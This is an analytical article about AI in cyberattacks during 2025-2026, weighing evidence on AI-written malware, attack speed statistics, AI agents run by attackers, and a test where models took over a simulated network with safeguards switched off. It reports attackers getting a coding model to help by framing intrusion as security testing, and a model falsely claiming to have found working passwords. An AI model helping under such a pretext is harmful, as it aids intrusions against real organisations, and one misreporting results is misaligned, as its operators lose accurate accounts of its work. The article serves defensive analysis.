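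None of this requires AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, found another group running a different backdoor through Google Sheets and cut it off by closing that group's cloud projects. But AI may have made the connection easier to program. CyberInsider points out that services like this are so well documented that AI tools can easily write code for them.

Chang and Singh saw repeated commands with typing errors in the spreadsheet, so a person was probably typing them. They attribute the campaign, with medium confidence, to a new Pakistan-linked group or a new branch of an older one, APT36. *Analyzing SHEET#CREEP*, by Sangwan, Gaikwad and Beardslee, describes a later SHEETCREEP campaign that used a diplomatic lure and hid the backdoor's settings differently.

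### Fake applicants and infected coding tools

Zscaler's other case, "Contagious Interview", combines two North Korean schemes. In one, operatives get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, which brings in a salary and access to the company's systems. In the other, attackers persuade engineers, for example at cryptocurrency firms, to download programming tools that contain malware. The attackers in the October 2026 theft from Binance used a similar trick, posing as recruiters and hiding malicious code in a coding assignment.

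AI's role is clearest in the false identities. Zscaler found AI-retouched profile photos and a study guide of more than 70 pages with answers to technical interview questions. The operatives' accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also held software for changing a voice or swapping a face on video. This suggests they planned to use such tools, but doesn't show that they used them in any particular interview.

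There is good evidence that the study guide was written with AI. Some answers contained the word "Certainly!", and others had leftover Markdown, the symbols chatbots use to format headings and bold text. A person writing a guide for colleagues would be unlikely to include both.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) separately reports that UNC2970, a North Korean group that impersonates recruiters, used Google's Gemini model to research security and defence companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries.

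For the malicious scripts, Zscaler relies on weaker signs, namely careful indentation, well-written error messages and emojis. It attributes the emojis to "a particular GenAI engine" but doesn't say which one.

### What an emoji proves

Chatbots usually write code for people who may need help understanding it, so they tend to explain each step in a comment and write error messages as full sentences, sometimes with a tick or a cross in front. Criminals have little reason to explain their code this way, so analysts notice these features in malware.

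The signs of AI use that remain in malware depend on the type of program. The attackers compiled SHEETCREEP, which translated it into a form a computer can run and removed any comments in the code. The error messages remained, and Chang and Singh found red crosses in them. FIREPOWER, another backdoor from the same campaign, is a script that runs directly from readable text, and its comments were intact.

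Some comments in the FIREPOWER script look like a chatbot's replies to a user. One contains the words "SINGLE FIX", and another refers to an "option A" that the published code doesn't explain. A chatbot might well refer to "option A" after offering its user a choice. But the script also misspells "extension" as "extention", which a language model would be unlikely to do, so a person probably wrote or edited part of it.

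Emojis in malware are strong evidence of AI use only if people rarely include them when writing malware without AI. Zscaler says this is uncommon but gives no figure. Programmers were putting ticks and crosses in status messages before ChatGPT existed, and language models presumably learned to do this from them.

Suppose attackers write a quarter of new malware with AI, and 40% of that malware contains emojis. (Both numbers are invented.) If 1% of human-written malware contains emojis, then AI helped to write 93% of the malware with emojis. If the rate for human-written malware is 5%, the share falls to 73%, and at 20% it falls to 40%.

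Several signs together are more convincing than one, but they aren't independent, since a tidy programmer may well produce tidy comments, error messages and indentation. An attacker may also have copied AI-written code from a public project without using a chatbot.

Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* that one further instruction to an AI tool can disguise revealing comments and names, though the program's behaviour stays recognisable. Analysts will therefore mostly catch attackers who don't disguise these signs, which could make AI-written malware look more amateurish than it is.

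Attackers can also plant false clues. Flores, Huq and colleagues, in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, mention North Korean groups that added Russian text to their malware to mislead investigators. Someone could add emojis for the same purpose, though it's hard to see what they would gain.

### Evidence that doesn't rely on style

Leftovers from a chatbot's interface are better evidence of AI use than neat code. ReliaQuest, a security company, gives the example of stray Markdown, which suggests that somebody copied a chatbot's answer with little editing. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found numbered citation markers inside malicious code. DeepSeek's chatbot inserts these markers when it searches the web, and a person would be unlikely to type them.

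Some malware contains traces of a specific AI product. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes COINBAIT, a fake cryptocurrency exchange that steals login details. Its code used a component from Lovable, an AI tool for building apps, and its images were hosted on Lovable's servers.

An AI provider's logs can be even better evidence, because they record what the attacker asked for. Google saw a group it calls UNC6418 use Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, the group targeted all of those accounts with phishing messages, which links the use of AI to a real attack. This link is often harder to make for malware, because an attacker can ask for code and never use it. Google also can't see what people ask other companies' models, and outsiders can't check its logs.

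The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google doesn't think the attackers used Gemini, so it presumably had no record of their prompts. It again relied on the code's style, basing its "high confidence" that AI was used on the textbook formatting, the many explanations and an invented severity score.

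The score is probably the best clue. Flaws normally receive an official score after somebody reports them, and the maker didn't know about this one. A criminal would have little reason to make up a score, but language models often invent plausible details.

### AI as author, component and tester

"AI malware" can mean malware that AI wrote, malware that queries an AI model while it runs, or malware that AI agents repeatedly test and revise.

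*EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks*, a September 2025 report by the security company Trend Micro, describes programs that AI apparently helped to write. Apps such as Recipe Lister worked as advertised while malware ran in the background and stole data from the user's browser. Trend Micro argues that AI produces clean, normal-looking code that scanners tend to miss. But clean code is weak evidence of AI, and the attackers had scrambled the malicious part. AI may have contributed mostly to the working app around it. The extent of the campaign is also unclear, because Trend Micro counted 56 cases in Europe but 58 in France alone.

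Palo Alto Networks also counts the same app as AI malware, but for a different reason. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from its research arm Unit 42, includes a Recipe Lister installer signed in the name of a company on Trend Micro's list. Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" and an example of criminals exploiting the popularity of AI brands, though that description is an odd fit for a recipe app.

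In other Trend Micro research, Flores and colleagues used Claude to recreate a spying toolkit from a public analysis. The result resembled the original as far as the analysis described it, but they concluded that turning such code into a working tool still takes expertise. They used a 2025 model, so a current one might require less. ITPro cites this research as evidence that attackers are "vibe coding" malware from published threat reports, but the code came from the researchers' own experiment, not from attackers.

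HONESTCUE, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report, is malware that sends requests to Gemini while it runs. It requests a small program that looks harmless out of context, then uses that program to fetch more malware. A scanner that inspects the original file can't find the program's code because Gemini hasn't generated it yet. Analysts can recognise AI's role from the requests to Gemini in the malware itself, without relying on clues such as emojis.

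HONESTCUE was probably an experiment by one person or a small group with limited skills. But Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) also mentions PROMPTSTEAL, malware of this type that the state-sponsored group APT28 used in real attacks on Ukraine.

Malware that depends on an outside model has to contact it, and defenders can look for those requests. In a company that uses AI heavily, though, the requests could blend in much as SHEETCREEP's do. Zscaler's average customer sends about 301,000 AI requests a day, so a few more to Gemini wouldn't stand out by number alone.

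In May 2026, Sophos found the clearest case of AI agents testing malware. An attacker had set up about 12 agents to develop malware and test it against security software from Sophos and two other companies. Some agents had supporting jobs, such as writing documentation or preparing the test computers. The attacker also instructed the agents to read published security research and reproduce its techniques. After each round of tests, the attacker revised the malware and tested it again. The operation produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 ways of avoiding detection.

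Those numbers cover everything the attacker tried, whether or not it worked. The agents reported that almost every module eventually succeeded, but Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* says the recorded results don't necessarily support this. People reviewed the work between rounds. Sophos found no AI in the malware the attacker deployed.

Sophos could see all this because the attacker's test computer had appeared under a customer's Sophos account. Investigators rarely see this much, so Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove, which seems likely.

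Sophos is less consistent about what happened next. In the report, its chief technology officer writes that the attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware (malware used for extortion) and steal data. But the press release for the same report, *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities*, describes defeating attacks "before they made it into the wild". Both could be true if Sophos protected its own customers and the attacker found victims elsewhere, but Sophos doesn't explain the difference.

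### How much reaches victims

Unit 42 collected 405 samples of malware with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers. Its products detected all 12. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

This is only partly reassuring, because the study's records from customers' computers end in June 2025, although Unit 42 published it in August 2026. The records are too old to cover HONESTCUE or the case Sophos found, and Zscaler discovered SHEETCREEP only in September 2025.

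Unit 42 also searched for exact copies, using a digital fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. If an attacker made a slightly different version for each victim, which AI makes easier, the search would have missed every version except the one in the collection.

Seven of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, a type of ransomware. Unit 42 takes the pace of seven versions in six days as a sign of AI use. AI may explain it, but a programmer making small changes could easily match that pace without AI.

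Arctic Wolf searched malware collections for signs of AI and found 22,331 files between February 2025 and February 2026. Antivirus programs that look for known patterns had missed 39% of them. About 8% contained code to query an AI model while running, and Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% to known groups.

But these files were selected by signs such as emojis and long comments, so the total depends on how reliable those signs are. If the search also picked up harmless scripts, antivirus programs would have been correct not to flag them. Some of the malware didn't work because it tried to load components that don't exist. The share from known groups may be small partly because experienced attackers are better at removing traces of AI.

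The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different kinds of detection. Arctic Wolf's 39% is for antivirus programs that compare a file with known malware, a method poorly suited to newly written code. Unit 42's products also monitor what a program does. When Arctic Wolf ran some of its samples in a laboratory, its own software blocked most of them before they could start, partly by analysing their structure. Both companies were testing products they sell, but university researchers Roedig and colleagues also found that rewritten malware could evade pattern matching and still be detected by its behaviour.

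### "Potent new malware strains"

The word "new" in ITPro's phrase is easier to defend than the rest, because AI helps attackers produce many versions of a program, some new enough to get past older antivirus software.

"Potent" is too strong a word for the malware in the article. *APT36*, a study by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues for the security company Bitdefender, describes the group's AI-made malware as a "high-volume, mediocre mass of implants". According to CyberInsider, this included SHEETCREEP. Chang and Singh describe SHEETCREEP as small, with few functions of its own. It contains code that looks up an identifier for the victim's network hardware but never uses the result.

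A mediocre backdoor can still do a lot of harm inside a ministry, and the number of backdoors matters too. In *AI malware*, a discussion hosted by the security company Expel, a speaker argues that the target hardly cares whether the attacker spent three months or three hours writing the code. That's true of a single attack, but if security software starts blocking the malware, an attacker who can replace it in three hours is a much bigger problem than one who needs three months.

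Zscaler judged that AI helped the attackers in the North Korean campaign without fundamentally changing their aims or techniques. The attackers in the later cases still want secrets, passwords and money, and most of their techniques are familiar, including those that the agents in the Sophos case copied from published research.

Two cases in Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report go further. PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns. This changes how malware works, because the attacker doesn't have to plan every step in advance. However, Google found no apps containing it in its official store and doesn't say how many people it affected.

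The zero-day exploit matters more, because finding an unknown flaw takes rarer skills than writing another backdoor. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second step of a login on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them in time. In February, Google had written that it hadn't yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. The exploit doesn't contradict that statement, because it came from criminals, but the word "potent" fits it much better than it fits the malware ITPro described.

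## Whether attacks are getting faster, and how much is due to AI

Criminals moved through company networks much faster in 2025 than in 2024. It is less clear how much of that was due to AI, because the headline averages don't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't. Zscaler's report doesn't help with either point, because it doesn't measure how long real intrusions take. Its 16-minute figure is the time a testing tool needed to make an AI system fail. Most of the good evidence of AI running attacks dates from the second half of 2026, after the period that the main speed figures cover.

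### One break-in, five clocks

Suppose a software maker announces a flaw in its print server at 9:00 on a Monday and releases a patch, but a hotel group doesn't install it. At 14:00 on Thursday, a gang that specialises in breaking in uses the flaw to take over the hotel group's print server. The gang's malware lets in a ransomware gang 22 seconds later. At 14:29 the intruders log in to a second computer, and at 15:12 they start copying guest records. The hotel group notices two weeks after the break-in.

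| Clock | What it times | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to exploitation | From the announcement of a flaw to an attack that uses it | 77 hours |
| Hand-off time | From the first gang's break-in to the second gang's access | 22 seconds |
| Breakout time | From the first foothold to the first move to another machine | 29 minutes |
| Time to data theft | From the first foothold to the first copying of data | 72 minutes |
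| Dwell time | From the first foothold to detection | 14 days |

The 77-hour figure is invented. The other four figures are real and from 2025, but they come from three companies that studied different intrusions, so the example isn't a typical case. Some of these times can also get shorter while others get longer, since a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has no reason to hurry.

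### The figures for 2025

CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time for criminals at 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies that the time fell by 40%, from about 48 minutes in 2024. In two individual cases, attackers broke out in 27 seconds, the fastest time recorded, and began taking data within four minutes. A simple script can also copy itself to a second machine in 27 seconds without AI.

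Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Report* (2026) covers more than 750 serious incidents. In the fastest quarter of them, attackers started taking data within 72 minutes, four times as fast as the year before, which implies an earlier figure of nearly five hours. The other three-quarters took longer, so 72 minutes is not the usual time.

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, shows the sharpest change. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of intrusion investigations in 2025. The median time for a hand-off between criminal groups fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Yet the median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise to espionage and to North Korean operatives in remote jobs. Cases of both kinds went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

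Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, and that change in mix could raise the median dwell time even if spies and criminals each worked at the same pace as before. A change in mix can also shift the average breakout time. That average may also include only intruders who reached a second machine. If defenders get better at catching slow intruders before then, the average falls even though no attacker has sped up.

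Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation also fell, from weeks to days, in the second half of 2025. CrowdStrike says attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before disclosure, which presumably means 42% of those that attackers used at all. Installing patches quickly doesn't help with the first attacks on those flaws.

Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, gives the earlier averages as 11 a month in 2026 and eight in 2025. AI could well be one reason for the increase. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that an AI system at Palo Alto Networks confirmed 14,090 flaws in open-source projects in two months, almost all of them previously unreported. But one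 month is a small sample, and defenders who look harder for zero-days will also count more of them.

### What else could explain the speed

CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts to AI. It also says that intruders now move through "trusted identities", meaning accounts that a company's systems already accept. An attacker with an employee's password can log in to the next machine without finding a flaw or installing malware.

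Palo Alto Networks found that 65% of the break-ins it investigated began with identity-based methods, such as stolen passwords or deceiving staff, and 22% began with a software flaw. Attackers exploited some weakness in logins or permissions in 89% of cases. THE Journal's round-up of research from August 2026 puts that share at 75% for a different set of investigations.

Stolen passwords and AI could both help explain faster attacks, because an attacker can use AI to write the message that tricks someone into giving up a password. Once stolen, though, the password works equally fast whether or not AI wrote the message. Attackers have long used stolen passwords, so these can explain a change in speed only if attackers used them more often or more effectively than before.

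Suppose, using invented numbers, that intruders with a stolen password take 15 minutes to break out and all others take an hour. The average is then 48 minutes if 27% of intruders have a stolen password, and 29 minutes if 69% do. Such a large shift in one year is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the drop. Mandiant did see voice phishing become the second most common way in, at 11%, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6%. In voice phishing, the attacker phones someone such as a help-desk worker and asks for a password reset, so a successful call can produce a working login before it ends.

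Mandiant's explanation for the faster hand-off doesn't involve AI. Gangs that break into networks used to sell the access on underground markets, where finding a buyer might take hours. Now many work directly for a second gang and install its tools during the first infection. The median hand-off time of 22 seconds is about what one would expect when one piece of malware downloads another. This is the biggest speed-up in any of the figures, though it covers three years rather than one. Other measured times may also be shorter because the second gang's tools are already in place.

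Breakout times were already falling before attackers had much AI to use. CrowdStrike's annual reports give averages of 98 minutes for 2021, 84 for 2022, 62 for 2023 and 48 for 2024. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain the drop from 2021 to 2022. From 2021 to 2024 the average fell by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025. On this rough calculation, the old trend accounts for about half of the latest drop, and the other nine minutes could be due to anything new, including AI. But four averages are too few to establish a trend reliably, and AI may have contributed to the drops in 2023 and 2024.

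CrowdStrike's other well-known figure, an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks", is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the text of the same announcement, CrowdStrike says that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their activity by 89%. If a group used a chatbot to write fake CVs and then carried out twice as many intrusions, all the extra intrusions might count, even if AI played no part in them. The total could also rise if CrowdStrike learned that more of the groups it tracks use AI.

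Palo Alto Networks attributes its reported fourfold increase to "AI and advanced automation", a phrase that covers both language models and the ordinary scripts criminals have used for decades.

Better evidence would compare intrusions with and without signs of AI use, among attackers of the same type who got in the same way. Investigators could also follow one group before and after it adopted AI. The timing of commands would be useful in either case, because a person needs time to read and think about each result, and needs sleep, whereas an agent can send the next command within seconds at any hour. The gaps between commands should have shrunk most if AI caused the speed-up, while intruders should need fewer commands to reach a second machine if passwords caused it. Incident-response companies probably have most of this data already.

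Mandiant, which handled many of the worst break-ins of 2025, found that attackers used AI to do research, deceive people and write malware, but that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. It doesn't consider 2025 the year when "breaches were the direct result of AI". Mandiant has little commercial reason to play down AI's role, since its owner sells AI-powered defences. Nearly all the cases below are from 2026, which fits its conclusion.

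### AI agents in real attacks

The first widely reported case is the espionage campaign that Zscaler's report used as its main example. Anthropic said in November 2025 that the Chinese state-sponsored group behind it had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers got the model to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

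Several security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, so other companies couldn't check their own networks for the same attackers or test the 80–90% estimate. Critics also pointed out that the attackers mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

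Even if the estimate is right, 80–90% is a share of the work, not of the time. If people's decisions take up half of the hours in a campaign, it could be at most twice as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. If the decisions take up a tenth, it could be up to ten times as fast. So an almost entirely automated attack can still be delayed for hours until someone approves the next step.

By the summer of 2026, attackers were letting AI work unsupervised for longer. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a criminal who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions for scanning and collecting passwords. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own errors and changing network addresses without help. This is good evidence of speed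 in one stage of an attack, after the original break-in.

Much of the autumn's activity involved ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing. The operator names a target, one AI agent divides the job into tasks, and other agents carry them out with hacking tools and store what they find. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX against banks, governments, hospitals and others since at least August (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

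Zscaler investigated one such campaign in October. Ladner (2026), in *Zscaler-ThreatLabz analysiert einen weltweiten KI-gestützten Cyberangriff*, reports that it was first discovered through attacks on South Korean financial institutions but reached organisations in many industries. The attacker used different models for different jobs. DeepSeek investigated each target first, and GLM, another Chinese model, checked its work for gaps. Grok did large research tasks, and other AI sessions reviewed the results. Each target had its own folder of notes and evidence, so an AI assistant could continue earlier work in a new session.

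Zscaler recovered the attacker's prompts, which are much stronger evidence of AI use than the emojis it relied on to identify AI-written malware. The attacker asked about selling stolen data, so the motive was probably money, and the language suggests a Chinese-speaking operator. Zscaler couldn't confirm in every case which model had run. It also calls the attack only partly automated, far short of the "autonomous, machine-speed attacks" that Desai described in January.

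CrowdStrike published a similar case on 29 October in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). VAPOR PANDA has links to China and has been active since 2021. According to Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, one operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. That is about 18 organisations a day, far more than one person could attack carefully by hand. In a single intrusion, the agents' planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

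AI increased the scale of VAPOR PANDA's attacks more than their speed. Because one person could run so many intrusions at once, the group would attack more organisations even if each intrusion took as long as before. Breakout time wouldn't measure this increase. It matters a lot to a company like the hotel group, which might once have been too small to be worth a skilled attacker's time.

Agents can also change their approach when something fails, which an ordinary script generally can't do unless its author anticipated the problem. Unit 42 describes an attacker's agent that ran into a target's strict settings and then searched for publicly known critical flaws, starting with ten product families.

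In late November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, by McCarthy and Ramati (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz, reported "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over three weeks. Some of this growth may reflect better detection, because Wiz had only recently described the traces such attacks leave, which helps investigators find them. But CrowdStrike, Zscaler, Google and the FBI all reported agent-run attacks that autumn, so a real increase seems very likely.

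### From a patch to an attack without a person

A patch protects the customers who install it, but it also lets attackers see which lines of code the maker changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. Skilled people have long compared the old and new versions of a program to find ways to attack anyone who hasn't updated. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker had automated the whole process.

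Google found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. It connects several AI models and keeps comparing the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it finds a likely flaw, it writes an exploit and runs it. If the hotel group's print server were on its list, the attack could come on Monday evening instead of Thursday. The server also held data stolen from victims, scripts for guessing passwords, and a tool that removed other attackers' backdoors. Comments in Russian suggest a Russian-speaking operator, but Google didn't name a group.

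Riley notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) that two months earlier, Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. So this was a real change, but some of the coverage went further than Google did. Otto writes that AI ran the whole attack without a human at any stage, but the passage he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting the flaw. A person may have run the other scripts, and presumably chose which applications to watch. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, was careful to say in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the automation went as far as gaining unauthorised access.

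It's also hard to tell how much damage exploit_agent did. Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. One comment on the server calls it a "pilot", so the operator may still have been trying it out. The stolen data shows that the operator had victims, but not that AI broke into all of them.

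An August campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, provides better numbers. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in the program before its maker knew about them. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used AI to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, on 31 August, a probably Russian-speaking attacker launched a much larger campaign. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that the attacker used AI to develop and test exploits in a home-made copy of a company network, then hit 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries. The attacker broke into eleven organisations within 26 seconds.

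Of the speeds in these cases, the 26 seconds probably has the least to do with AI, because once an exploit works, an ordinary script can send it to hundreds of servers at the same time. AI more likely saved time in the days before, when the attacker was writing and testing the exploit. In one victim's network, the attacker got control of an administrator account for the whole network within minutes. PaperCut made that easier because it runs with the highest privileges on a Windows machine by default, and companies usually connect it to the system that manages their staff's accounts.

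AI doesn't always produce exploits that work. The makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Defenders still have to check them, which takes time they could spend on patching.

Google also found that the current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". An agent that tries one thing after another leaves many traces, so a company that watches its network has a good chance of noticing. This helps companies that can respond quickly, but Google expects the tools to become harder to detect as the models improve.

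John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told reporters that most attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Desai and colleagues at Zscaler made a similar point in January, writing that attackers used AI to accelerate existing tactics, which is also the main conclusion of THE Journal's round-up. The remedies are therefore mostly old ones, such as installing patches and limiting what each account can do, but companies have less time to apply them. If attackers need a day instead of three weeks to exploit a flaw, a hotel group that patches its servers once a month is exposed for most of the month instead of about a week.

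### Two OpenAI models and a simulated network

So far, the attackers in these cases have often used cheap or freely available AI models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, showed what stronger models can do. The institute, which is part of the UK government, tests AI models on simulated company networks called "cyber ranges". Zero Energy, its hardest range, has stronger security than the earlier ones, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in.

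Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete one of its much easier ranges, a small and weakly defended network. Progress in those eight months was very fast.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a 75% success rate would do that about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

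Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may matter most, since agents tend to be noisy and a security team would have many chances to notice one in five hours. The safeguards are less reassuring, because the attackers in the two ARTEX campaigns made heavy use of DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and run without the maker's restrictions. OpenAI's safeguards will protect companies only until models like that become as capable as OpenAI's.

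The five hours also can't be compared directly with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because the model had to take over an entire network, while breakout time measures only how long an attacker takes to reach a second machine. To find out whether the model is faster than people, the institute would have to give a skilled human team the same network and head start. A team of experts would charge far more for five hours' work than the $50 the run cost, and an attacker who can pay for one run can probably pay for a hundred.
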